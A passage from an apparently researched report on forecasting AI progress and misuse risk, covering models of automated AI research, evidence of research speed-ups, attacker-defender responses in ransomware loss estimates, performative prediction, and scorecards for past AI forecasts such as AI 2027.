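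Such results depend heavily on the modeller, as this model's history shows. The group's earlier model for *AI 2027*, with its middle settings, predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027. The December 2025 model moved that to December 2031. About two years of the change came from lowering the estimate of how much AI would speed up research before that point, partly because the old model ignored diminishing returns and contained a programming error. Accounting for the computing power that experiments need added about a year. The AI Futures Project says that better modelling changed its views more than new evidence did.

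An even more influential parameter sets whether successive doublings of the time horizon become easier, apart from any help AI gives to research. Thomas Kwa reports in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) that changing this parameter could move the date of fully automated coding from 2028 to 2049.

Kwa's own model cuts the number of parameters from 33 to eight and doesn't use time horizons. Software efficiency S grows at the rate

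(L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β).

L is the number of human researchers, C is computing power, and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. Dividing L by 1 − f represents people moving to the tasks that AI can't do yet. The exponents α and ζ set how much extra labour and computing power help, and β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. As C and S grow, f rises along an S-shaped curve towards 100% but never reaches it.

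The median simulation reaches 99% automation in 2032. The date depends most on β and on how much AI must improve to automate each further share of the work. Kwa describes his inputs as educated guesses and spent about 15 hours on the project. He also doubts that anyone can test the model on earlier years, because AI had automated very little research before 2025. The same problem affects every model of the loop.

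In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added a way to forecast the date of automated coding without using the time horizon. It uses *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers, and assumes that uplift minus one doubles at regular intervals. Daniel Kokotajlo, another author, estimated a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 when AI can replace the programmers. Uplift minus one would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and gives May 2028. If today's uplift is only 1.2, the same calculation takes 33 months and gives May 2029.

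The group found that this method gave similar dates to the time horizon and to a third method based on AI companies' revenue. This agreement is weaker support than three independent forecasts would give, because the same people chose the settings for all three. They tried to choose the settings before looking at the results, but acknowledge that they may have favoured their existing views. Their forecasts also assume that progress goes as fast as technically possible, with no government action to slow it.

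### How much AI speeds up research now

In METR's first randomised trial, in early 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, although they believed it had made them faster. A later METR study found speed-ups of 1.04 to 1.2 times, according to the AI Futures Project. METR thought these figures were too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part in a study that might make them work without it.

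Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures. In September 2025, especially heavy users of its coding tool reported a median speed-up of 1.25. An internal survey in April 2026 found an average of 4. Taken at face value, these figures imply that uplift minus one grew twelvefold in seven months, from 0.25 to 3. But the surveys covered different people and used different kinds of average, and the first METR trial gives good reason to distrust programmers' estimates of their own speed.

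Chan and colleagues cite another measure from Anthropic. The share of its research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. By Amdahl's law, doing 26% of the work instantly would make the whole 1.35 times as fast. AI's help with the other tasks would increase this speedup, while time spent checking AI's work would reduce it.

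In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up of AI research in a safety report on its Gemini 4 Argon model. According to iXBT's *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ* (2026), the company based its assessment on internal data and interviews with 12 senior managers and specialists. AI wrote more than 75% of the company's production code, but people still had to edit about 88% of changes. The share of changes that staff handed over entirely to AI rose from 7.5% in April to 11.9% in September.

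Google DeepMind also tracks its models on an index of 92 tests. The index rose by 0.091 points a month before April 2026 and 0.118 afterwards, which is 30% faster. The difference was not statistically significant, but the data don't rule out a fairly large speed-up. Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more investment and computing power.

Seven weeks later the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different impression in an interview with the Financial Times. Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026) reports that he credited the Gemini 4 models' faster releases and better performance to advances in AI that improves itself. But unwire.hk's *AI 自我改進帶動 Gemini 能力躍升* (2026) notes that he credited self-improvement with only part of the progress and gave no figure. Xataka's *Gemini 4 ha dado un salto enorme en calidad* adds that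 he attributed much of the improvement to investments made six or seven months earlier and said there had been no sudden change.

The two accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest. The interview also covered models released after Argon, and AI can help with nearly every task without measurably changing the overall pace. For example, if AI doubles the speed of coding, and coding takes up half the time in software research, that research goes 1.33 times as fast. If software accounts for 46% of progress, capability then grows only about 15% faster, and Google DeepMind's index couldn't reliably detect even a 30% change. Kavukcuoglu also had a commercial reason to emphasize the technology, since investors were worried about Alphabet's plan to spend about $205 billion in 2026, mostly on AI infrastructure.

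METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, which suggests a larger effect, at least at that company. This finding is harder to explain by staff optimism, but it doesn't separate AI's contribution from that of extra chips, people or better ideas. The evidence therefore supports some speed-up at the leading companies by late 2026, plausibly anywhere from a few percent to a doubling.

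### Whether research will hit a bottleneck

The main objection to forecasts of an explosion in AI progress is that researchers need scarce chips to test new ideas. If experiments are the bottleneck, a million more AI researchers will spend most of their time waiting to run them.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tested this with data on four leading AI companies from 2014 to 2024. In their main model, extra researchers could largely make up for a shortage of computing power. In a second version, which assumes that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest AI models, extra researchers could make up for almost none of it. The same data thus support opposite conclusions, depending on whether researchers can learn from small experiments what will work in large models.

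Those who expect an explosion reply that researchers already predict the behaviour of large models from much smaller ones, and that AI could learn to do this better. AI with good research taste could also choose fewer and more useful experiments. A common third reply is that better algorithms will let experiments use less compute. But this doesn't help by itself in Whitfill and Wu's pessimistic version, because better algorithms also make the largest models more powerful, and experiments have to grow to match them.

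Some steps take time no matter how many researchers there are. Training a leading model, for example, can take three months or more. In the example with r at 1.5, the fifth doubling takes only 2.4 months, so the model meant to speed up the next round might not be ready. Companies could partly avoid this delay by repeatedly improving a model they have already trained. When the AI Futures Project added training runs to its forecasting model in August 2026, the later stages became somewhat slower, but fast progress remained possible.

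Large numbers of researchers also get in each other's way, and some problems have to be solved in order. If expert-level AI needs no more computing power to run than today's models, Chan and colleagues estimate that one developer's chips could run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million human researchers, compared with the thousands the leading companies employ. But in July 2026 Epoch AI argued that limits on parallel work could delay an explosion in AI progress even with millions of automated researchers.

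Data could be a bottleneck in some fields but not others. In programming and mathematics, AI can generate its own attempts and a computer can check them. In biology, checking an attempt may require a slow and expensive laboratory experiment. Hacking is closer to programming in this respect, so someone forecasting cyberattacks has more reason to allow for AI speeding up AI research than someone forecasting engineered epidemics.

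In *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a July 2025 workshop, Newman, Khan and colleagues note that some observers take AI's role in research as evidence that full automation is coming and could bring rapid acceleration, while others see an ordinary extension of existing software tools. In an earlier survey that Google DeepMind cites, the median AI researcher gave a 20% chance of explosive growth within two years of human-level AI. Most of those answers came before AI wrote much code at AI companies, so they are a poor guide to what researchers would say now.

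For a forecast only eighteen months ahead, the ransomware team can reasonably allow for software research becoming up to twice as fast and test a more extreme case separately. A ministry planning for 2035 has to model the feedback loop, because plausible values of r lead to very different futures by then. Sarma and colleagues suggest revising long-range assumptions once AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. When exactly half is automated, Amdahl's law limits the speed-up to a factor of two, so this threshold would give some warning before the loop became very fast. The threshold would work only if AI companies measured the automated share in the same way and reported it to someone outside the company.

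## Allowing for attackers, defenders and the forecast's own influence

Faster AI progress would give better tools to defenders as well as attackers, so the team can't work out the 2028 loss from AI capability alone. It also has to predict how each side will react to the other. Engineers developed probabilistic risk assessment for equipment, which doesn't react to people's plans the way a ransomware gang can. A gang can wait for a holiday weekend, when security staff are away, or pass over a well-defended firm and attack a less protected one.

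Suppose small firms adopt AI-based defences that cut the attackers' success rate from 7% to 5.5%. If nothing else changes, the expected yearly loss falls from $55.4 million to $43.6 million (120 × 30 × 0.055 × $220,000).

Gangs will probably respond, though. Suppose half the firms have the new defences, so that attacks on them succeed 4% of the time, while attacks on the other firms still succeed 7% of the time. Gangs that can tell which firms have the new defences will prefer to attack the others.

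| How gangs respond | Overall success rate | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|
| They attack all firms equally | 5.5% | $43.6 million |
| Half the attacks on defended firms move to undefended ones | 6.25% | $49.5 million |
| All the attacks on defended firms move to undefended ones | 7% | $55.4 million |

If all the attacks move to undefended firms, the defences protect the firms that bought them but don't reduce the total loss. An insurer that covers only defended firms would receive no more claims, while a ministry that counts losses at all small firms would see no improvement.

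Attacks can also move to victims outside the forecast. Suppose half the attacks on defended firms go to medical clinics instead, where 7% succeed and each success costs $500,000. Losses at small firms fall to $35.6 million, but clinics lose another $31.5 million. The combined loss, $67.1 million, is more than if no firm had bought the defences. AI could redirect attacks even if small firms do nothing, because it may help gangs reach larger and better-defended victims. Murray and colleagues call this *target uplift*.

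### The dispute over terrorism risk

After the attacks of September 2001, the US Department of Homeland Security assessed terrorism risk by multiplying the chance of an attack, the chance that it succeeds and the damage if it does. SaferAI's equation has much the same form. In 2010 Ezell and colleagues defended this approach, arguing that probabilities about terrorists, like those about natural hazards, depend on the analyst's knowledge. Brown and Cox (2011) disagreed in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, because terrorists act on their own knowledge, which may include the analysis.

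Suppose experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely, and the attackers see the ranking. The attackers might avoid the top two because defenders will be ready for them, and the bottom two because those seem unlikely to work. They would then carry out the third, and the ranking would be wrong. If they instead trusted the experts to know what works, they would carry out the top-ranked attack, and the ranking would be right even if the experts had ordered the attacks at random.

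Keeping the analysis secret doesn't solve the problem, because attackers can do their own research. In another of Brown and Cox's examples, attackers choose between plan A, with a 30% chance of success, and plan B, with a 60% chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded. Defenders can reduce the deaths to 100,000 for one of the plans, or to 200,000 for both.

Attackers who can find out beforehand whether B would work will switch to A in the 40% of cases where it wouldn't. Splitting the defences then saves 576,000 lives on average, while defending only against B, the obvious choice, saves 540,000. The table uses the same numbers to compare expected deaths under different assumptions about what attackers can learn. It assumes that attackers choose A if they know both plans would work.

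| What attackers can learn beforehand | Defend heavily against B | Defend lightly against both |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing useful | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B would work | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether A and B would work | 342,000 | 144,000 |

Splitting the defences leads to 60,000 more deaths if the attackers learn nothing useful, but 198,000 fewer if they can check both plans. Brown and Cox recommend *robust* choices like this, which limit the worst expected loss across everything the attackers might plausibly know. They also claim that risk in this example is lowest if attackers can research both plans, because the attackers then sometimes give up. This is less convincing, because those attackers give up only when both plans would have failed anyway, so their giving up saves nobody.

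Records of past attacks can also mislead. Brown and Cox invent the following record of how often two types of attack succeeded:

| Attackers | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Type B works better than type A for both elite and ordinary attackers. Its overall success rate is lower only because ordinary attackers made nearly all the type B attempts. An analyst who saw only the totals would strengthen the defences against type A, and if that pushed attackers to type B, each group's success rate would roughly double. The ransomware team's estimates of 20% for getting in through software flaws and 10% for stolen passwords could hide the same pattern if skilled gangs favour software flaws.

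Ezell and Collins replied in a letter that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know, and that Brown and Cox had not shown that their methods would work beyond toy examples. They also pointed to a US military project for predicting political crises, whose standards were 80% accuracy and 70% precision. Brown and Cox answered in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011) that analysts can't allow for facts they don't have, and that one counterexample is enough to refute a general claim. They quoted an evaluation of the crisis project, which found that simple models could nearly meet its standards by relying on past events, although a model that only predicts that past patterns will continue misses every new conflict.

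The objection about toy examples is stronger than Brown and Cox allowed. Their examples prove that the formula can fail, but not that it usually does, and a government still has to divide its budget among thousands of targets. Brown and Cox list established techniques for dividing it, but neither article compares those techniques with the formula on real attacks.

Their criticism is also more serious for some kinds of misuse than for others. Ransomware gangs attack so often that analysts can revise their estimates as they see how the gangs respond to new defences. State hackers who plan a single large blackout may reveal nothing until they act.

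### Modelling the attacker's choice

Game theory lets forecasters calculate what would serve attackers best instead of guessing what they will do. In a simple version, defenders act first and plan their defences expecting attackers to see them and choose the most rewarding target.

Suppose, as before, that 30% of ransomware victims pay $100,000, so each successful attack earns a gang $30,000 on average. Suppose also that each attempt costs the gang $1,500 in time and tools. An attempt on an undefended firm earns an average of 7% of $30,000, or $2,100. An attempt on a defended firm earns an average of $1,200, which is less than the attempt costs, so gangs that recognise the defences will attack only undefended firms.

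If gangs can't see the defences, an average attempt earns 5.5% of $30,000, or $1,650, and they keep attacking everyone. But once three-quarters of firms have hidden defences, the average falls to $1,425 and attacking small firms no longer pays, so even undefended firms become safer. A ministry might therefore subsidise hidden defences rather than visible ones. It couldn't use a model with a fixed number of attacks to make that choice.

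This calculation assumes that gangs know the odds and care only about money. Standard game theory usually assumes that each side knows the other's aims, which is often unrealistic for terrorists. *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling*, by Rios and Rios Insua, explores *adversarial risk analysis*, which doesn't need this assumption. The defender puts probabilities on what the attackers want and know, works out their best attack in each case, and derives the chance of each attack. *Intelligent Adversary Risk Analysis*, by Parnell, Smith and Moxley (2009), presents a bioterrorism model in which attackers can also observe weaknesses.

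In *A Comparative Analysis of PRA and Intelligent Adversary Methods*, Merrick and Parnell (2011) compared several approaches, using the screening of shipping containers for radiological material as the test case. They found it hard to estimate directly what attackers will choose, especially when attackers adapt to the defences. Modelling the attackers' decision breaks this judgement into smaller ones and shows how the risk shifts. But it adds no data on what the attackers want, so the final probabilities can be just as uncertain.

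### Whether AI has helped attackers or defenders more

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 shows that attackers use AI, but not that AI has helped them more than it has helped defenders. Murray and colleagues cite examples from 2025 of AI giving attackers meaningful help. The Semperis survey gives evidence of how widely attackers use AI, and the UK AI Security Institute's tests show how capable AI is, though only against a network with no active defenders. None of these sources measures how many attacks AI helped to stop. SaferAI's risk models can't replace that measurement, because their results are estimates and leave out new defences.

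Total losses can't answer the question either. In the team's example, AI helps attackers raise their success rate from 5% to 7%, and defenders then use AI to bring it down to 5.5%, undoing three-quarters of the increase. The expected loss is still $43.6 million, more than twice the $20 million expected without AI, mainly because gangs make more attempts. To bring the loss back to $20 million, defenders would have to cut the success rate to about 2.5%, half the rate before AI.

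The team would learn more from success rates per attempt at similar firms with and without AI-based defences. Without such data, it should test a wide range of success rates, including some below the 5% expected without AI.

SaferAI's models suggest that AI helps attackers most with getting into a network, running malicious code and doing the final damage. SaferAI hopes defenders will use such findings to decide what to protect first. If they do, losses may be lower than the models predict.

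### Forecasts that change what happens

*The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948) describes an imaginary bank that is sound until a rumour spreads that it is about to fail. Depositors rush to withdraw their money, and the bank fails. Merton defines a *self-fulfilling prophecy* as one that starts out false and comes true because people act on it. Whoever made the prophecy can then cite the outcome as proof that they were right all along. Merton also mentions the opposite case, in which people's reactions prevent the predicted event. Neither can happen with a forecast of Halley's comet, because astronomers' predictions don't affect its orbit.

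A forecast can also become a target. Moore's law began as Gordon Moore's observation about how quickly the number of components on a computer chip was growing. Sarma and colleagues quote him as later calling it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because every company knew it would fall behind if it didn't keep up. The American semiconductor industry used the law as a baseline for its shared plans, which helped companies, investors and governments coordinate research. The law's long success is therefore partly evidence of how much the industry was willing to spend on meeting it. Anyone extending the trend would also have to ask whether companies could still afford to keep up.

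Sarma and colleagues argue that AI forecasts have similar effects. Forecasts of rapid progress attract money and talent and make regulation seem more urgent, while pessimistic ones may reduce investment or make people complacent. The researchers don't measure these effects. The effects can also work against each other. For example, a forecast that AI will soon be able to cause blackouts might attract investors to the companies building it and also lead governments to restrict them.

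Forecasters also need to consider whether a new policy will change the behaviour their data describe. Economists call this problem the *Lucas critique*, after Robert Lucas's 1976 argument. In a classic example, past data showed that higher inflation went with lower unemployment, so a government might have expected to reduce unemployment by accepting more inflation. But once people expect higher inflation, they set wages and prices differently, and the old relationship no longer holds.

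The ransomware team would face the same problem if a government banned ransom payments. If firms obeyed the ban, gangs would lose their main income from these attacks. Many might stop attacking small firms, while others might steal more data to sell. The team can't estimate these reactions from records of years when paying was legal. If it ignored them and only removed the ransom from its estimate without AI, it would predict a 15% fall in losses, because ransom makes up an average of $30,000 of the $200,000 that each successful attack costs.

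### A forecast that remains right after publication

A published forecast can change what people do and still come true, if the forecaster finds a number that remains right after people react to it. Mathematicians call such a number a *fixed point*. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed this in 1954, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain in *Performative Prediction* (2023). The 1954 results countered the economist Oskar Morgenstern's 1928 argument that an authoritative economic forecast would change the economy and so invalidate itself.

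Suppose a ministry wants to publish the chance of a serious attack next year. Without a forecast the risk would be 20%, but every percentage point in the published figure prompts precautions that reduce the risk by half a point:

actual risk = 20% − ½ × published forecast

If the ministry publishes 20%, the risk falls to 10%, so the forecast is too high. If it publishes 10%, the risk is 15%, so the forecast is too low. The forecast f equals the actual risk only when f = 20% − f/2, which gives 13.3%.

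If the ministry could measure the risk after each forecast, it could find this number without knowing the formula. It would publish each measured risk as its next forecast, and the forecasts would run 20%, 10%, 15%, 12.5%, 13.75% and so on, approaching 13.3%. But if people reacted three times as strongly, the forecasts would alternate between 20% and zero forever.

A fixed point always exists if small changes in the forecast cause only small changes in the risk. Suppose instead that firms buy backups only if the forecast is at least 10%, and that the backups cut the risk from 20% to 5%. Any forecast below 10% is then too low, and any forecast of 10% or more is too high.

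*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows that forecasters can overcome even this problem by choosing at random between forecasts. In the example, the ministry could publish 9.9% a third of the time and 10% the rest of the time. The average risk would then be 10%, almost exactly the average forecast. The method needs many observations of how people respond, so it suits a hospital that predicts heart disease in thousands of patients better than a ministry that makes one forecast.

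This work belongs to the study of *performative prediction*, which Perdomo and others began in 2020 for machine-learning models whose predictions change the outcomes they predict. One of its main findings is that an accurate forecast may not be a good one. Announcing a 50% chance that a bank will fail might make it fail half the time, while announcing that it is safe might keep it safe. Both forecasts could be accurate, but the bank's customers would much prefer the second. In the ministry's case, publishing 20% would be inaccurate but would reduce the risk to 10%, which is lower than it would be if the ministry published the accurate forecast.

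The ministry might therefore be tempted to exaggerate, but people would probably stop responding once they noticed. Even if it published 13.3% and that proved correct over many years, nobody could tell from the record how people had reacted, because the risk could have been 13.3% all along and everyone could have ignored the forecast.

### Warnings and predictions

Suppose the ransomware team publishes a forecast of $55.4 million, small firms respond by buying defences, and losses come to $43.6 million. The forecast was 27% too high, although it may have been right about what would have happened if nobody had acted. Anyone whose alarming forecast fails can say this, so the team should make the claim testable by stating in advance which responses would reduce losses and by how much. If losses are lower than forecast but few firms have bought defences, the forecast was wrong for some other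 reason. If many have bought them, the team can compare firms with and without defences, but it also has to check whether gangs switched from attacking one group to attacking the other.

The team should also separate its warning from its prediction. A warning describes what will happen if people don't respond, such as losses of $55 million if small firms don't improve their defences. A prediction includes the response the team expects, such as losses of $44 million because half the firms will adopt AI-based defences. An insurer needs the prediction to set premiums. A ministry deciding whether to subsidise defences needs a separate forecast for each policy, including doing nothing.

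*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of research on performative prediction, describes a similar distinction in medicine, where doctors predict an illness partly to prevent it. According to the review, forecasters who want accuracy can model how people will respond to a prediction and adjust it. An insurer can avoid some of this work by keeping its forecast private, but it still has to allow for how attackers and defenders respond to each other.

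Scenarios can include how attackers and defenders respond. In the Centre for Future Generations' scenario Decentralised mayhem, for example, AI companies respond to the attacks by selling defensive models. Officials who use the British Government Office for Science's scenarios can add a policy and work through how people might react. Scenario writers can include reactions that nobody has measured, such as gangs attacking clinics instead of small firms, but they usually don't estimate how large those reactions would be.

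In a risk model, the team has to put a number on each response. Murray and colleagues describe their mappings from AI capabilities to risk as static, so the same test score implies the same risk whatever firms do. For each policy it wanted to compare, the team would have to ask its experts for new estimates of both the success rate and the number of attempts, because better defences can change both. The model would still leave out any reaction the team hadn't thought to ask about.

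## Scoring the methods against what happened

Enough AI forecasts have reached their target dates since 2022 to check how accurate the methods have been, although hardly any of them concern harm from misuse. Probabilities, ranges and scenarios with dated events each need a different kind of score.

### Scores for probabilities, ranges and dates

For probabilities, the usual measure is the Brier score, the squared gap between forecast and outcome. In the 2025 AI forecasting survey, which Epoch AI analysed, forecasters estimated how likely OpenAI was to raise its official rating of the danger from its models in several areas. The median forecast was 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting on their own, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three, so the scores are 0.4², 0.35² and 0.7², which average 0.26. Someone who answered 50% every time would have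 scored 0.25. Three questions are far too few to show that the forecasters lack skill, but knowing the subject gave them no advantage on these three.

The simplest measure for ranges is *coverage*, the share of results that fall inside them. A forecaster's 80% ranges should contain the result about 80% of the time. When Todd checked five of his own forecasts about AI, three results fell within his ranges, and progress was much faster than he had expected in the other two. If those were 80% ranges and the questions were independent, a well-calibrated forecaster would do at least that badly about a quarter of the time.

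Anyone can reach 100% coverage by making their ranges wide enough. The *interval score* discourages this by adding the width of the range to a penalty for missing, so lower scores are better. For an 80% range, the penalty is ten times the distance from the result to the nearest end of the range. Suppose one analyst's 80% range for ransomware losses is $30 million to $80 million and another's is $10 million to $120 million. If losses come to $60 million, the first scores 50 and the second 110. If they come to $90 million, the first scores 50 + 10 × 10 = 150, while the second still scores 110.

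A dated scenario should be scored by its *pace ratio*, the time it allowed for some amount of progress divided by the time that progress actually took. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) found that the scenario's predictions for August 2025 had essentially come true by the end of September, and put the delay at about a month. A reader replied that the scenario had been published only in April. A delay of about a month on a four-month forecast means progress was 20% to 25% slower than predicted.

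The ratio also gives a revised date:

new date = start + (predicted date − start) / pace

In *AI 2027*, AI takes over a company's coding at the start of 2027, 1.75 years after April 2025. At 75% of the predicted pace, this would take 2.33 years and happen around the end of July 2027. At 60%, it would happen in early 2028. These estimates apply one ratio to the whole scenario, which is doubtful because progress in it is supposed to speed up.

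### The gradings of AI 2027

The authors of *AI 2027* have graded it themselves, twice in full. In February 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) put progress on measurable quantities at about 65% of the predicted pace, and judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on schedule. Some of the individual results were:

| Prediction | *AI 2027* | What happened |
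|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's head start over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The 65% depends on several judgement calls. The authors averaged within categories before combining them. If they had averaged the 15 individual predictions instead, the mean would have been 75% and the median 84%. They rejected this because seven of the 15 concern computing power. That is a fair reason, but the choice changes the result by up to 19 percentage points.

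Even progress on the time horizon, which METR measures independently, could be scored in two ways. It ran at 1.04 times the pace of a trajectory from the forecasters' April 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the trajectory they originally published, which contained an error.

The lowest grade, 17%, was for how much AI speeds up software research. One of the authors explained in a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts that this was mostly due to a revised estimate of the starting point. After METR's trial found that AI had slowed programmers down, the group lowered its estimate of the speed-up in early 2025. By the revised estimate, the speed-up reached the level assumed for the start of the story only at the end of that year. The AI Futures Project has conceded that this arguably makes the grade unfairly harsh.

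In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) raised the overall figure to between 70% and 90%, with 75% as its single number. The rise from 65% to 75% isn't a trend that shows AI sped up, because the update also changed the method and dropped older predictions, including those for mid-2025 benchmark scores, which had done badly.

The August grading also recorded two clear misses outside technology. *AI 2027* had China merging its AI projects by mid-2026, which apparently didn't happen. The largest numerical error was in public attention to AI, which didn't increase in the poll the authors had chosen. AI seemed to them much more prominent than a year earlier, so they wondered whether they had picked a poor measure. In the comments on *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, a reader objected that he trusted the poll more than their impressions, because people who work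 on AI mostly meet others who care about it. He was right to, because a forecaster who may replace a measure after seeing the result can make almost any prediction look correct. Another suggestion in the same discussion was to leave public attention out of the pace ratio, because AI doesn't improve faster when more people notice it. That is sensible too, as long as the miss still counts against the scenario.

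By November the results had partly reversed. METR guessed that AI had caused around 80% of the recent doubling in Anthropic's pace. According to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), this would put AI's contribution to research, which had scored worst in February, five months ahead of the scenario.

METR would not have been surprised by any speed-up from 1.3 to 3 times, so the five months could easily shrink or disappear. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought such updates went in the right direction, but he worried that some people were overreacting and said they should have updated months earlier. Forecasters who want to learn from *AI 2027* should probably use the whole range of pace ratios, from about 0.6 to slightly above 1, rather than the latest figure.

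### "What 2026 Looks Like" and other stories

Kokotajlo wrote an earlier scenario, "What 2026 Looks Like", in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT's release. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) picked out 35 claims from the scenario's account of 2022 to 2024.

| Year described | Right | Partly right or ambiguous | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
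| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 19 | 9 | 7 |

The share of claims that were fully right fell from 78% for the first year to 44% for the third. That is still a strong record for a story written when the technology barely existed as a product. The correct claims included roughly how much computation the largest training run of 2024 would use, and that revenue would be high enough to pay back training costs within about a year.

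One person did the grading in about an hour, though, mostly by intuition, and he changed several scores after showing them to Eli Lifland, Kokotajlo's co-author on *AI 2027*. The claims also vary widely in difficulty, and one was simply that hype was building. When the grader had an AI model score the claims about 2022 and 2023, its scores differed from his by an average of 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 2. The model couldn't search the web, which explains some of the gap, but a second human grader would surely have disagreed with some scores too.

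Kokotajlo reviewed the scenario himself in an interview with Collier (2026), *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. He had foreseen chatbots, then models that write notes to themselves before answering, then groups of AI agents that check each other's work. He underestimated how many people would talk to chatbots by 2026, expecting hundreds of millions. But he had expected new chip factories to open sooner than they did and AI models to learn by playing video games.

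Kokotajlo's worst misses concerned politics. His scenario included a flood of AI propaganda, AI censorship, and an internet split into separate systems for people of different ideologies. He said he had basically missed on propaganda, though he thought the effect might be larger than anyone can see, since bot farm operators don't publish their results.

This miss matters most here because propaganda is a form of misuse. Kokotajlo was largely right about what AI would be able to do, but wrong about how many people would use it for propaganda and what would follow. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, finds the same pattern in both of Kokotajlo's scenarios and argues that extending trend lines works for technology but can't show how voters, governments or China will react. A forecast of misuse always includes claims about how people will behave, so the ransomware team has more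 reason to trust a scenario's account of what models can do in 2028 than its account of what gangs do with them.

There is also a selection effect. People still discuss "What 2026 Looks Like" because it did well, and nobody has collected and graded all the other AI scenarios from 2021.

The 2024 essay "Situational Awareness" predicted human-level AI by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) rates three of the essay's main predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade. The wrong prediction was that open-source models would fade. Anyone who relied on it to forecast misuse would have badly underestimated what criminals can download.

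The State of AI Report, a yearly review of the field, ends each edition with about ten predictions and grades them a year later. Of 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, it counts 33 as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong. Because the predictions carry no probabilities, the 48% success rate could reflect either poor judgement or a preference for bold predictions.

### The 2025 survey

Surveys avoid some of these problems because the organisers fix the questions in advance and ask everyone the same ones. Epoch AI reports that 421 people took part in the 2025 survey. Most found it through the newsletter or social media posts of the AI Digest, which organised it, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. The last column of the table shows the actual gain divided by the gain the median forecaster expected. Both gains start from the best score after OpenAI announced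 its o3 model in December 2024.

| Benchmark | Starting score | Forecast for end of 2025 | Result | Actual gain ÷ expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.06 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.56 |
| Cybench (hacking) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.74 |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.35 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.04 |

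The forecasts are good on the whole. The largest underestimate is on Cybench, which SaferAI uses as an indicator in its cyberattack models. Judging by the few dozen written explanations, some forecasters thought the puzzles were hard and didn't extend the trend. Others expected companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores because they would invite scrutiny.

The 30% forecast for weapons was too low for a similar reason. Many forecasters doubted that AI could meaningfully help people with only basic training in biology, but by the end of the year OpenAI's models apparently could. The group therefore underestimated AI on the two topics closest to misuse, even though it was unusually worried about AI.

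The survey's forecasts of wider effects were too low for revenue and too high for public concern. The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the survey's starting figure, which was several months old. Forecasters expected 2% of Americans to name computers and technological change as the country's most important problem, about three times the actual share.

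People who expected human-level AI by 2030 were no more accurate over one year than those who expected it later, so their one-year results can't be used to judge their views of the next decade.

### The persuasion tournament and the expert panel

Forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament looked further ahead and did worse on AI. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 questions with known answers, out of 172. The table gives the probability that each group assigned to what happened.

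| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The superforecasters gave these four outcomes less than a 10% chance on average. All four depend on the same rapid improvement in language models, so they are closer to one big surprise than four. Both groups expected far more progress than occurred on green hydrogen and on machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, so the superforecasters were not simply underestimating new technology.

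Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters were no more accurate than a formula that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual, but not clearly more accurate than the formula. Many of the questions concerned slow trends or rare events that didn't happen, which suits simple formulas. Still, a forecaster should have a specific reason for departing from a trend, since judgement alone didn't clearly improve on the formula here.

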